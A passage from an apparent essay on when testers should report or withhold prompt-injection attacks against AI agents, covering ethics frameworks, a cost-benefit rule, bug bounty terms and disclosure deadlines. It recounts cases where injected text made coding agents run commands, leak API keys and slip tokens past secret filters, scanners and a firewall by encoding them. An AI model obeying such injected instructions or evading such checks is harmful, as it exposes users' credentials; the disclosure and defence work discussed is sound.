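| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | $1.70 | $12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200 | $29 | $200 |

Even $200 may be far too low for an attack that works against Opus 4.5 in one of the 24 main scenarios, out of 37, where nobody in the $40,000 competition succeeded against that model. Participants made an average of only about 320 attempts on it per scenario, so more effort might have produced a success, but nobody knows how much that would have cost.

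The fourth premise is weak for more ordinary attacks. Dziemian and colleagues hope to update their benchmark every quarter through new competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a similar plan to keep a private leaderboard and refresh it through future contests. If testers will have to replace their attacks within months anyway, they lose only those months of use by reporting the attacks now.

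The difficulty of replacing an attack also gives some idea of how dangerous it is to keep secret, since an attack that is easy to replace is probably easy for criminals to find. One that is hard to replace is safer to keep secret in that respect, but if it works against one of the strongest models, a leak could harm more people.

Progress in AI may strengthen the case for reporting. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit software flaws. If AI also speeds up the search for prompt injections, testers will replace reported attacks more easily, and others will discover secret ones sooner.

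### Whether a holder may accept risks for other people

The email assistant's users never agreed to go without a fix so that someone could measure the assistant's security. Whoever is keeping the attack secret can't easily ask them, since there may be 100,000 users and asking would alert the vendor.

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) sets out principles for research on computer systems, adapted from American guidelines for medical and behavioural research. Under these principles, an ethics board may waive the requirement for people's consent only if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm their rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform people afterwards.

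Those conditions apply to study participants, and the assistant's users aren't participants. But *The Menlo Report* extends its general principles to anyone the research might harm. If the same conditions were applied to users, a holder could withhold an injection that makes the assistant write a haiku, but not one that makes it send login codes to a stranger.

Researchers should also weigh the risks to individuals against the benefits to society, leaving out the benefits to themselves. A publication or a prize therefore doesn't count as a reason to keep an attack secret. When researchers can't contact everyone at risk, *The Menlo Report* suggests notifying a service provider that can reduce the harm. For a prompt injection, that provider is normally the vendor, which is the company that the holder of the attack doesn't want to tell.

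Staying silent about a flaw is less bad than using it in an attack, because the holder didn't create the flaw and users would be in the same danger if nobody had looked for it. But the holder is now one of the few people who can reduce that danger, and can do so by sending a message.

*The Menlo Report* notes that companies may be able to consent for their customers when researchers can't reach them individually. A vendor could therefore agree in advance that its testers will hold back some attacks until a fixed date. This is better than a tester deciding alone, though the vendor may care more about its scores than about its customers' safety.

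People can also reason carefully about such a case and still disagree. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, imagine researchers who find a flaw in a medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. They assume that nobody can repair the implant and nobody will ever exploit the flaw. If the researchers publish, some patients may have the implant removed and lose the ten years of life it would have given them. Someone who looks only at consequences would keep the flaw secret, while someone who starts from people's rights would publish it, because patients are entitled to make an informed choice about their own treatment.

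Secrecy is harder to defend for most prompt injections. The vendor still exists and can often act on a report, criminals may find the attack, and a private report doesn't frighten users. In another scenario from Kohno and colleagues, researchers find a flaw in an ordinary manufacturer's product, and both ways of reasoning lead them to tell the manufacturer before the public. The choice is harder if the company would sue the researchers and never fix the flaw, or if nobody knows how likely criminals are to discover it.

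Competition hosts and evaluators may also have made promises. Kohno and colleagues describe a conference reviewer who reads a confidential paper about a serious flaw in a product made by the reviewer's employer. Telling the employer could protect millions of users, but the reviewer has promised to keep the paper confidential. The two ways of reasoning again lead to opposite answers. An evaluator would face a similar choice if an attack found during confidential work for one company also worked on a rival's product. The evaluator could ask the first company for permission to share the attack, but it would be better to settle the question in the contract before testing starts.

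The fifth premise therefore holds for attacks that could do little harm, and perhaps for somewhat riskier ones if the vendor has agreed to a short delay, but not for attacks that could badly hurt people who know nothing about them.

### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding which software flaws found by the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies it should keep for hacking operations. Several agencies make these decisions together. "Equities" are the competing interests at stake.

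Someone with a prompt injection needs to answer nearly the same questions as a US agency deciding whether to disclose a security flaw. Under the charter published by the United States Government (2017), agencies should disclose a flaw unless they can show an overriding interest in using it. They consider how widely people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and whether the vendor would produce a patch that users would install. They weigh this against how useful the flaw would be for intelligence, law enforcement or other operations, and whether they could get the same benefit by other means.

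The charter also allows options between disclosure and secrecy, such as advising some organisations on how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. The agencies must reconsider the flaws they keep secret. According to the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023, ten of which were reconsidered cases from earlier years.

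Critics object that outsiders can't check the process. The Open Technology Institute, which campaigned for reform, welcomed the charter's release but called the process "highly secretive" in New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). The later figures only partly answer that complaint because, as Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out, the government didn't reveal how many flaws it kept. The 39 could be nearly all the flaws it considered or a small fraction of them, so outsiders can't tell whether disclosure is the default in practice. The government also listed the number of disclosed flaws that vendors had patched as "unknown".

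Secret flaws can also be stolen. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of the NSA's attack tools in 2016, which increased the pressure for transparency. The Washington Times (2017) reported that attackers had used lost government hacking tools in large attacks on victims in the United States and abroad. A tester who keeps 200 working injections in a file runs the same risk on a smaller scale, because a thief could use them without having to rediscover them.

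One important difference is that a government agency can keep using a flaw to break into other people's computers until the flaw is fixed, whereas a tester only needs a measurement. Once the test is over, the tester has much less reason to keep the attack secret. Even someone who thinks the government is right to keep some flaws secret for years could therefore object to a tester doing the same.

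Testers also tend to decide with less supervision. The VEP includes agencies responsible for defending computers as well as those that want to break into them, whereas a single independent researcher may estimate the danger, judge the value of the test and benefit from the resulting paper. Kohno and colleagues warn researchers not to use ethical theories to justify something they have already decided to do. Testers could guard against this by asking someone with no stake in the test to check their estimates.

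The government's process may have to change. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that AI will soon lead to the discovery of a great many new vulnerabilities, which the present arrangements aren't suited to handle. Testers whose programs find hundreds of injections can't debate each one at length either, so they need a simpler way to decide what to do with them.

### A rule for deciding

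The holder should report an attack when the harm that a report would prevent during the delay is greater than the cost of replacing the evidence. In symbols, report now if:

p × L × s > C

Here p is the chance that someone uses the attack against real users while the holder would otherwise stay silent. L is the total loss if that happens, and s is the share of the loss that a report would prevent. C is the cost of getting equally good evidence another way.

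If no replacement exists, C is the value of the evidence. In the hospital example, suppose an accurate test would spare the staff $200,000 in expected losses. If the testers can buy an equally good set of attacks for $3,000 before the hospital decides, reporting the old set costs them $3,000. If they can't get new attacks in time at any price, reporting the old set costs the staff $200,000. C is close to zero for evidence that won't affect any decision, however hard the attack was to find.

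The rule weighs users' losses against testers' expenses, although different people bear them. Some harms, such as the exposure of medical records, are also hard to express in dollars. When the two sides are close, the holder should report the attack, because the users had no say in the decision.

### A structural flaw and a weak string

All the numbers in these two examples are invented. In the first, a browser agent with two million users loads images from any website, so an injection can make it leak login codes. The holder wants to keep the attack secret for 90 days. Criminals have a 5% chance of finding and using it in that time. If they do, they will reach 100,000 users and succeed against 10% of them. Each victim will lose $100, for a total of $1 million.

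If the holder reports today, the vendor will need 30 days to restrict the images, and the fix will then stop 90% of such attacks. The fix will be in place for two-thirds of the period, so the report prevents 60% of the expected loss. A skilled tester could find an equally informative attack in about a week, for $3,000.

In the second example, the holder has a string that makes an agent buy the wrong item in a simulated shop the holder built. The string works 2% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that it would work at all on a real product. If it did, and criminals used it on 100,000 people, 2,000 of them would lose $20 each. The vendor would probably just add the string to its training examples, which would prevent a quarter of the loss. A tester could write a similar string in a few hours, for $100.

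| | Structural flaw | Weak string |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack works on a real product | 100% | 1% |
| Chance that criminals then find and use it within 90 days | 5% | 5% |
| Loss if they do | $1,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Share of the loss that a report would prevent | 60% | 25% |
| **Expected harm prevented by a report** | **$30,000** | **$5** |
| **Cost of replacing the evidence** | **$3,000** | **$100** |
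| Better choice | Report now | Keep for testing |

For the structural flaw, reporting is still better even if the holder has greatly overestimated the criminals' chances. If the true chance is 1%, the report would still prevent $6,000 in losses. The answer is more sensitive to what the vendor does. If it only blocks the reported string and leaves the images alone, a report might prevent 5% of the loss, or $2,500, and keeping the attack would be slightly better. The holder should therefore find out how the vendor has handled similar reports. Keeping the attack would also be better if replacing it cost more than $30,000, which could happen if it were one of the few that beat a very robust model.

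For the weak string, the decision depends mainly on whether the attack works outside the simulation. If the holder tries it on a real shopping agent and it works 2% of the time there too, the chance that it works on a real product rises from the 1% in the first row to 100%. The expected harm prevented rises from $5 to $500, and the holder should report. Reporting becomes the better choice once that chance passes 20%. If the chance stays at 1%, a better fix wouldn't change the decision, because even one that stopped every attack would prevent only $20 in expected losses.

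The second decision doesn't matter much, since an attack that costs $100 to replace isn't a very valuable test. The holder could reasonably send it to the vendor as a research finding. But someone with hundreds of such strings should consider that reading them would take staff time the vendor might otherwise use to fix the image flaw.

If the holder of the structural flaw stayed silent, there would be a 95% chance of nothing bad happening in those 90 days. The holder might then feel that secrecy had been the right choice. Kohno and colleagues distinguish between judging an action by its actual results and judging it by the results that were likely at the time. The second view is fairer to people who have to decide without knowing the future, and it implies that the holder chose wrongly and got lucky. By the same standard, someone who keeps a truly low-risk attack secret and has very bad luck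 may have decided well.

### Waiting for a test or sharing part of an attack

The rule may allow a short delay but not a long one. With the structural flaw, each day the fix is delayed costs users about $500 in expected losses. If the holder has a test of the agent booked in three days, waiting for it costs users $1,500 and saves the $3,000 needed to replace the attack. Users' losses reach $3,000 at six days, and after that the holder should report even if the test has been postponed.

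Even that three-day delay is open to objection. Leaking login codes is more than a minimal risk, so by the standards of *The Menlo Report* the holder should report without waiting. The calculation also holds only if the danger is the same every day, which may not be true of a newly launched feature. A holder who does wait should set a reporting date in advance, and report immediately if there is any sign that someone else has the attack.

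Partial sharing can sometimes avoid the choice between reporting and secrecy. The holder of the structural flaw could tell the vendor that the agent loads images from any website, and demonstrate the leak by asking the agent for it directly as the user. The vendor can then restrict the images without receiving the attack string. After the fix, the holder can run the string again to see whether the agent still tries to obey it, even though the software now blocks the result. Users get nearly all the benefit of a full report, and the holder keeps most of the evidence.

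The mbgsec essay, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, also separates the flaw from the prompt. It recommends publishing the prompts, but that would end their use as unseen tests and give criminals a working example while the vendor was still preparing its fix.

This approach has limits. A vendor may not believe the flaw matters until it sees a real injection exploit it, so it may ask for the string. Some attacks also have no separate flaw to describe. The holder of the newsletter attack could warn the vendor that an email can hide other messages from the summary, but the vendor would probably want the string to see how it gets the model to leave them out.

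Another form of partial sharing is to give the attacks to a third party, as the Arena's organisers did with the British and American government institutes. The institutes can then run tests that the companies haven't prepared for. This doesn't protect users unless an institute tells the companies what they need to know, and each extra copy of the attacks increases the risk of theft.

Secrecy with no end date is reasonable only for attacks like the weak string, and only while the estimates stay the same. They could change if a vendor lets its shopping agent pay without asking the user, or if a new model is easier to fool. The US government's practice of reconsidering old decisions is worth copying, but a yearly review would be too slow for products whose models may last only a few months. The holder should instead repeat the calculation whenever the vendor changes the model or gives the agent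 new powers.

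## Making the report: bug bounties, deadlines and publication

Once the holder decides to report an attack, they have to prove to the vendor that it works, find out which other products it affects, choose where to send the report and agree on a date for making it public. Many companies take reports through bug bounties, whose terms determine what the company pays for and can affect whether the attack is still useful as a test.

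### Aonan Guan's three reports

In October 2025, the security engineer Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic program that checks proposed changes to a software project for security problems. Project owners run it on GitHub, where it can start automatically when someone proposes a change. Guan (2026) explains in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that the program copied the title of each proposed change directly into Claude's prompt. Guan wrote a title telling Claude to run `whoami`, a harmless command that prints the current user's name, and to present the output as a security finding. Claude ran the command, and the program posted the result as a comment on the change.

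*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic then asked whether the same trick could steal anything more sensitive. Guan got Claude to list the running programs and their settings, and the comment now contained an Anthropic key and a GitHub token, which work like passwords. A real attacker could have copied them, renamed the proposal "fix typo", closed it and deleted the comment.

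In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100. The company blocked the command Guan had used to list the programs, though Guan says another common command gets the same information. It also warned in its documentation that the tool isn't hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted changes.

Guan then tried the idea on other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Google's Gemini CLI Action answers issues, GitHub's term for bug reports and requests. The researchers added a fake section of "trusted content" to an issue, and Gemini posted its own key where anyone could read it. Google paid $1,337, according to Guan, Lyons and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, although The Next Web described the sum as undisclosed.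 Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had responded by adding protective instructions to Gemini's prompt but had not changed the agent's tools.

The third agent, GitHub's Copilot Agent, was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections outside the model:

1. A filter removed secrets from the settings that the agent's commands could see. The programs that had started those commands still held the secrets, and the agent could read them there.
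2. A scanner checked the agent's work for text that looked like a token. The agent encoded the tokens in a different form, so the scanner didn't recognise them.
3. A firewall blocked most outside websites. The agent had to be able to send its work to GitHub, so it put the encoded tokens in a file there, which the attacker could download.

Guan hid the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display. The victim saw an innocent request and assigned the issue to Copilot. GitHub first closed the report, saying it already knew about the problem and couldn't reproduce it. Guan then took apart Copilot's code and found the list of secrets that the filter was supposed to remove, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It called the problem a known limitation of its architecture and said it was looking for ways to restrict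 it further.

When Guan published the attacks on 15 April 2026, none of the three companies had issued a CVE or an advisory. Guan told Lyons that some people had set their projects to keep using a vulnerable version and might never find out that they were at risk. The Next Web points out that vulnerability scanners can't flag a vulnerability that has no CVE.

None of the companies answered Lyons's questions, but their replies to Guan contain a defence. Anthropic said it had never designed the tool to withstand prompt injection, and it recommends a GitHub setting that makes a project owner approve outsiders' changes before the tool runs. Guan also acknowledges that GitHub withholds secrets by default when a change comes from an outsider's copy of the project. An owner would usually have had to loosen that default before a stranger could use the Claude attack, and the CVE Program generally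 doesn't count a well-documented settings change by an authorised user as a vulnerability.

That is a fair argument against a CVE for the Claude flaw, but a weak one against telling customers. Anthropic rated the flaw as critical and changed its code in response. People using an older version didn't get the change, and few of them would have checked the documentation again for a new warning. An advisory would have done less for Copilot's users, because GitHub runs that agent itself and nobody can stay on an old version. It could still have told them to check old issues for hidden instructions.

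A commentary reposted by ThreatCluster complains that AI companies tend to call flaws in their own products "expected behavior", though they don't always do so. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reported that Anthropic had assigned a CVE to a later flaw in Claude Code that let a prompt injection run commands and steal credentials.

### What to send

Guan set a good example by starting with a harmless command and going further when Anthropic asked. In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it, to stay out of other people's accounts and to keep none of the data they come across. To demonstrate the newsletter attack, a researcher could open an account with the email assistant, send it a made-up message from a client, and then send the newsletter.

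The report also needs enough detail for the vendor to repeat the attack. Anthropic pays nothing for an attack it can't repeat, and it may close reports from scanners or AI programs that describe only a theoretical problem. When Longpre and colleagues consulted AI companies about their reporting system FLARE-AI, the companies wanted to know the model, its version, the reporter's location and how the reporter had accessed the model. Of these details, most reporting forms include only the model's name. The access method matters because people use Claude through Anthropic's website, through its programming interface and inside other companies' products, and a flaw may exist in only one of these. Someone reporting an attack on an agent should also include the tools and permissions it had, the settings they changed, and the number of attempts and successes.

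Companies also told Longpre and colleagues that they prioritize reports differently if the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to. Of the 12 reporting systems in the comparison, only those of CERT/CC and Google include a question about this, so reporters should mention any past or planned publication even if the form has no space for it.

Holding or sending the evidence of an attack can occasionally be a crime, for example when the attack makes a model produce sexual images of children. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.

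### Which injections the bounties cover

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as ordinary security flaws. It covers injections that, at least 50% of the time, take over a user's agent and make it leak sensitive data or do something harmful. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programs for particular kinds, such as those that extract dangerous biological information. If a reporter chooses the wrong program, OpenAI moves the report between this bounty and its older one for security flaws.

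OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts its staff will use to measure the 50% success rate. Suppose they try an attack ten times and accept it if at least five attempts succeed. They would then accept an attack that truly works half the time in only 62% of cases, and one that works 40% of the time in 37% of cases. CAISI's takeover of ChatGPT Agent, which worked about half the time, would have been a borderline case. The announcement also doesn't specify whether several emails that each rarely work could count together as one attack.

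Google's AI bug bounty program, which started in October 2025, covers data leaks and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection, according to Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*. Press accounts of the program are confusing. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that prompt injections are out of scope, but it also says that Google pays for attacks that change or leak a victim's data, and an injection can do both.

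Google's bounty program excludes problems with what a model writes. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report those through the product's feedback button, which also records the model version and other details that Google's safety teams need. So a report that an injection made Gemini insult the user goes through the feedback button, while a report that an injection made Gemini delete the user's files goes to the bounty program.

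Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data in its main products, and up to $15,000 for reports of sensitive data leaks. Actual payments are often smaller. At one event for AI bug hunters, Google paid $400,000 for 70 valid reports, an average of about $5,700 each, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

Google once treated many of these problems separately from security flaws. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an "abuse risk" often comes with a useful feature that Google would rather protect than remove. An injection can easily be both. Under the new program, one panel considers each report for both kinds of reward and pays the higher one, so the reporter doesn't have to argue about the category.

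Anthropic's public bounty covers its code and infrastructure. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and other problems with the model's responses, which researchers can report to a separate email address. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name. Guan's report suggests that Anthropic will pay when an injection exposes credentials, but an injection that only changes a summary might count as a problem with the model's response.

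Anthropic may, at its discretion, pay $100 for a report that leads it only to update its documentation. Guan received the same amount, but the policy doesn't explain that payment, because it dates from six months later and Anthropic had also changed its code. Anthropic now treats most flaws in its GitHub tools as less important than those in its core products.

Microsoft typically pays nothing for an injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. It also normally excludes flaws that are already public and categories of flaw for which it is working on a broad fix. Anthropic has a similar rule for reports about bypassing Claude Code's permission prompt for running commands. It is preparing a general fix and expects to close many of these reports as duplicates.

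| Company | Injections it pays for | What it normally excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Those that hijack a user's agent and cause harm or leak data, at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks |
| Google | Those that leak sensitive data or make the product take rogue actions | Problems with what the model writes |
| Anthropic | None named, but it has paid for one that exposed credentials | Problems with the model's responses |
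| Microsoft | Those that affect the security of someone other than the attacker | Public flaws, and types it is already working to fix |

Each company would treat the newsletter attack differently. Google might pay for it because it marks a message as read, which changes the victim's account. OpenAI would first ask whether it works half the time. Anthropic might object that leaving the contract out of a summary is only a bad answer, and Microsoft might question whether hiding an email affects security. The manager misses the deadline whichever company's rules apply, so whether a bounty covers an attack is a poor guide to whether the attack is worth reporting.

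### How the terms affect later tests

Someone who reports an attack through a bounty can usually keep running it on their own accounts, but the vendor has the text and may have broad rights over it. People who report to Anthropic give it full rights to use the report to address vulnerabilities, including by sharing it with third parties where necessary. Anthropic could therefore train Claude on the text or pass it to another company whose software is involved, so the reporter could no longer be sure that the other company had never seen it.

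Researchers who report a vulnerability have less freedom to share it. Anthropic asks them not to tell the public or any third party that the vulnerability exists until the company gives written permission. An evaluator who had promised a set of working attacks to a government institute would need that permission before including the reported one. The policy allows researchers to report similar flaws to other companies, and Anthropic promises never to restrict such reports.

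Anthropic also requires bounty participants to use a special email address for their test accounts and to attach their username to every request. This helps the company check a report, but it makes it easy for the company to find everything else the person tried, including any attacks they are keeping secret.

Keeping some attacks secret also creates a problem under the legal terms. Anthropic generally presumes that researchers are acting in good faith if, among other things, they test its systems for the sole purpose of finding flaws and reporting them to the company. Testers who plan to report half their attacks and keep the rest have a second purpose, so they couldn't count on that presumption, though Anthropic might still decide that they acted in good faith. They would do better to get written permission for the whole plan before they start.

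Payment rules also discourage reporters from sending every attack they find. Anthropic pays once for all vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. If ten strings leak data through the same flaw, the finder earns nothing extra for sending more than one. Withholding the rest matters little if the vendor fixes the flaw, but it matters more if the vendor only trains the model on the examples it receives.

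A small payment may not cover the cost of replacing the attack. At the prices assumed earlier, producing a successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 takes about $200 of labour, so a tester thinking only of money would keep it rather than sell it for $100. But under the earlier rule, the decision depends on the danger to users, regardless of the reward.

### When several companies have the same flaw

Guan found the same pattern in three products and suspected it would also work on agents that handle email or workplace chat. Someone who finds a flaw like this can't count on one company to warn the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could well have the same flaw.

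The holder should first list the products that give an agent the same access, then test each one they are allowed to test. Some products involve more than one company. Microsoft tells people who find a flaw in an OpenAI model to report it to OpenAI, but OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers OpenAI's own products. If an injection works on Copilot because of how an OpenAI model reads text, neither program might cover it, so the holder should send it to both. Flaws in shared software are becoming easier to report. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* says that Microsoft now pays for flaws in other people's code if they affect its products.

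Filling in all the forms takes time. Longpre and colleagues counted seven fields on OpenAI's security form and 53 on MITRE's, and the forms use different categories for the same problem. With FLARE-AI, the reporter fills in one form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests which companies, government agencies and databases should get it. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it privately. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for thieves.

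Security researchers tried early versions of the system by reporting real flaws they had found, and Longpre and colleagues corrected the parts that confused the researchers. The team hasn't yet measured whether the system leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster. The system makes it very easy to send an attack to a dozen organisations, so someone who wants to keep using the attack as a test should send its exact text only to those that need it, and give the rest a description.

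Guan waited to publish until GitHub had dealt with the report it received, five months after Guan first wrote to Anthropic. If Guan had published the attack on Claude in November, when Anthropic paid for it, anyone could have tried the same idea on Gemini and Copilot.

With several vendors, however, the slowest can hold up everyone else. If each of three vendors has an independent 80% chance of finishing its fix within 90 days, there is only a 51% chance that all three will. The finder should therefore notify the vendors on the same day, give them the same deadline, and tell them in advance what will happen if one misses it.

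### Choosing a deadline

CERT/CC's long-standing policy is to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not there is a fix. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair is unusually difficult. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor fixes the flaw in that time, the team normally publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that people have time to install it. It allows only seven days for flaws that criminals are already exploiting.

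OpenAI's fix for the attack that followed ShadowLeak and Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak both took longer than CERT/CC's deadline allows. Microsoft's fix also took longer than Project Zero's deadline allows.

Project Zero's extra 30 days make sense for software that people have to update themselves. They matter less for an agent on the vendor's servers, because everyone gets the fix at once. For a hosted agent, 90 days with no extension is a reasonable upper limit, and 45 days is enough if the vendor only has to switch off a feature such as loading images. If criminals start using the attack, whoever holds it should tell the vendor at once and warn users within days.

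Anthropic's terms contain no such limit. The company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it expects them to wait for written confirmation before publishing and sets no deadline for giving it. A researcher can ask Anthropic to agree to an end date when sending the report. If Anthropic refuses, the researcher may have to choose between publishing on time and keeping the legal protection that comes with following the policy. Asking CERT/CC to mediate could also put that protection at risk, because it would mean telling a third party.

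In 2025, Project Zero also began publicly naming the affected company and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving details. This partly answers the mbgsec essay's complaint that customers know nothing during an embargo. Someone following Anthropic's terms would need permission to do the same, because the terms restrict disclosing even that a vulnerability exists.

### The dispute over embargoes

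An embargo helps only while attackers don't know about the flaw. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, wrote on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, that these projects were getting a constant stream of reports from people who had used language models to search the code. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling them in secret. Stanley also worried that AI companies might train on what maintainers typed into their models while preparing a fix, and so reveal the flaw to other users.

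Dahlman (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, defended embargoes in a reply the same day. The list accepts embargoes of at most 14 days, much less than the time a company needs to train a large model, so Dahlman argued that a leak through training shouldn't be the main concern. Dahlman also argued that other people are much more likely to rediscover a flaw that someone found with a small model on a home computer than one that Anthropic found by spending tens of thousands of dollars. AI has made flaws easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, so in Dahlman's view publishing sooner would only interrupt the people fixing them.

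The next day, Clemens Lang, who works on encryption software at Red Hat, reported that several independent groups using language models had found the same flaws while the first reports were still under embargo. Bachmeyer (2026) later argued from this that maintainers should treat such flaws as already public, because working in secret slows repairs and maintainers can't know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet. Alan Coopersmith noted that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that run the internet's address system seemed to agree with Stanley.

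In the same thread, ROI AI (2026) called it careless to publish the reports because public descriptions give attackers a guide. ROI AI had reported about a dozen flaws to one project and hadn't heard that any were duplicates. Bachmeyer, who suspected that ROI AI was an AI program promoting a product, answered that many maintainers no longer reply to bad reports. ROI AI accepted that maintainers could work on a repair in public if they left out the sensitive details.

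The disagreement is about how likely attackers are to find the flaw and how much an embargo delays the repair. Suppose a team needs 30 days to fix a flaw in secret but only ten in the open. Attackers can use the flaw for all ten days if the team works in the open, but under an embargo they can use it only after finding it themselves. If there is a 20% chance that they find it within the 30 days, and the risk is the same every day, users are exposed for about three days on average. If the chance is 80%, the average is about 15 days. The embargo exposes users for longer on average only when the chance is above 58%.

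Lang's duplicates show that honest researchers often find the same flaws, and criminals with the same tools probably find some of them too. But Lang gave no rate, so we can't tell how many flaws pass the 58% mark. Bachmeyer's argument is strongest for flaws that a cheap, widely available model finds in a few minutes.

The case for working in public is weaker for most prompt injections. Anyone can help repair an open-source program, so working in public can be faster. Outsiders can't repair ChatGPT or the email assistant, even if they understand the flaw. Publishing the attack string early would help attackers at once and help the vendor very little. If the holder found the attack with an ordinary AI search tool, it is better to shorten the embargo than to drop it. A duplicate report also suggests that the string is no longer a good secret test, because at least one other person has it.

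### Legal protection and reporting duties

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its research rules. Anthropic makes this promise to people who research and disclose flaws in good faith, but decides for itself who has done so. People reporting flaws may not make threats or demand payment for the information. Microsoft also has a safe harbour for its bounty program.

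Such a promise covers only the company that makes it. An agent may also visit websites, open mailboxes and use programs that belong to people who have made no such promise. OpenAI requires researchers who test agents connected to outside tools to follow the tool providers' terms too. The safest way to test a browser agent is on a website that the researcher has built.

A company also can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

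*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI companies accept reports on a much wider range of flaws and offer legal protection to the people who submit them. This would help researchers whose findings fall outside today's bounties. Someone who plans to withhold some attacks would still need to ask how the protection applies to those.

From 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, but not independent researchers, to report some flaws. A company that sells software or connected devices in the EU must notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It must give more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. It must also tell the affected users.

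A researcher who demonstrates an injection against their own account doesn't trigger this duty, because the Act applies to malicious use. A vendor that receives the report privately therefore doesn't have to notify anyone unless it learns of real attacks. The Act clearly covers programs that people install, such as browser extensions, and the online services they depend on. It may not cover an assistant that people use only through a website.

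Someone who knows of an attack may report it to the European authorities, but the Act doesn't penalize them for keeping it secret. From December 2027, it will require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed. For products the Act covers, that should make it harder for a vendor to fix a flaw without telling customers, as happened with Guan's first report.

### Checking the fix and publishing

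The holder should rerun the attack and some paraphrases of it before publishing, and should ask the vendor to tell them when the fix is live. If OpenAI had told Radware as soon as it patched ShadowLeak, Radware could apparently have tested the patch a month earlier.

If the attack still works, the holder should send the vendor the new result and decide whether to extend the deadline. A few extra days are reasonable if the vendor has nearly finished a fix. If the vendor closes the report without changing anything, the holder has been given no reason to wait longer, but should check the bounty terms before publishing. It may be worth challenging the decision first. GitHub, for example, reopened Guan's report after seeing better evidence.

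The published account should tell users whether they are affected and what they can do. Guan's post explained which GitHub settings exposed a project, and advised owners to give an agent only the tools and passwords it needs. If the vendor publishes no advisory, a post like this may be the only warning customers get, so it should also list the affected versions and the date of any fix. If the vendor won't assign a CVE, the researcher can ask CERT/CC, which assigns some itself.

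The account should also include how often the attack worked and whether the vendor closed the path the attack used or only blocked some wording, so that customers can judge how far to trust the fix. Customers don't need the attack string, and while variants of it still work, publishing it would help criminals more than customers.

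## Reporting attacks while keeping a usable test

A tester with hundreds of attacks can send different ones to different vendors, which leaves each vendor's users exposed to the attacks that vendor didn't receive. The tester can also keep all the attacks for a few months before reporting them, which leaves every vendor's users exposed in the meantime.

### Who receives the Arena's attacks

The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena give each partner company only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while the British and American institutes get everything. The public gets the scenarios, the judging software and the 95 attacks on Qwen. Dziemian considers these attacks safe to publish because none of them worked on a closed model. They may still work on a copy of Qwen that a business runs on its own computers, and only that business can replace the copy.

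The organisers describe the reusable templates, such as the fake control panel, only in general terms to prevent misuse. But even from a general description, a vendor can write hundreds of fake control panels and train its model on them. The Arena's secret attacks of that type then differ less from the model's training data, although nobody has leaked them.

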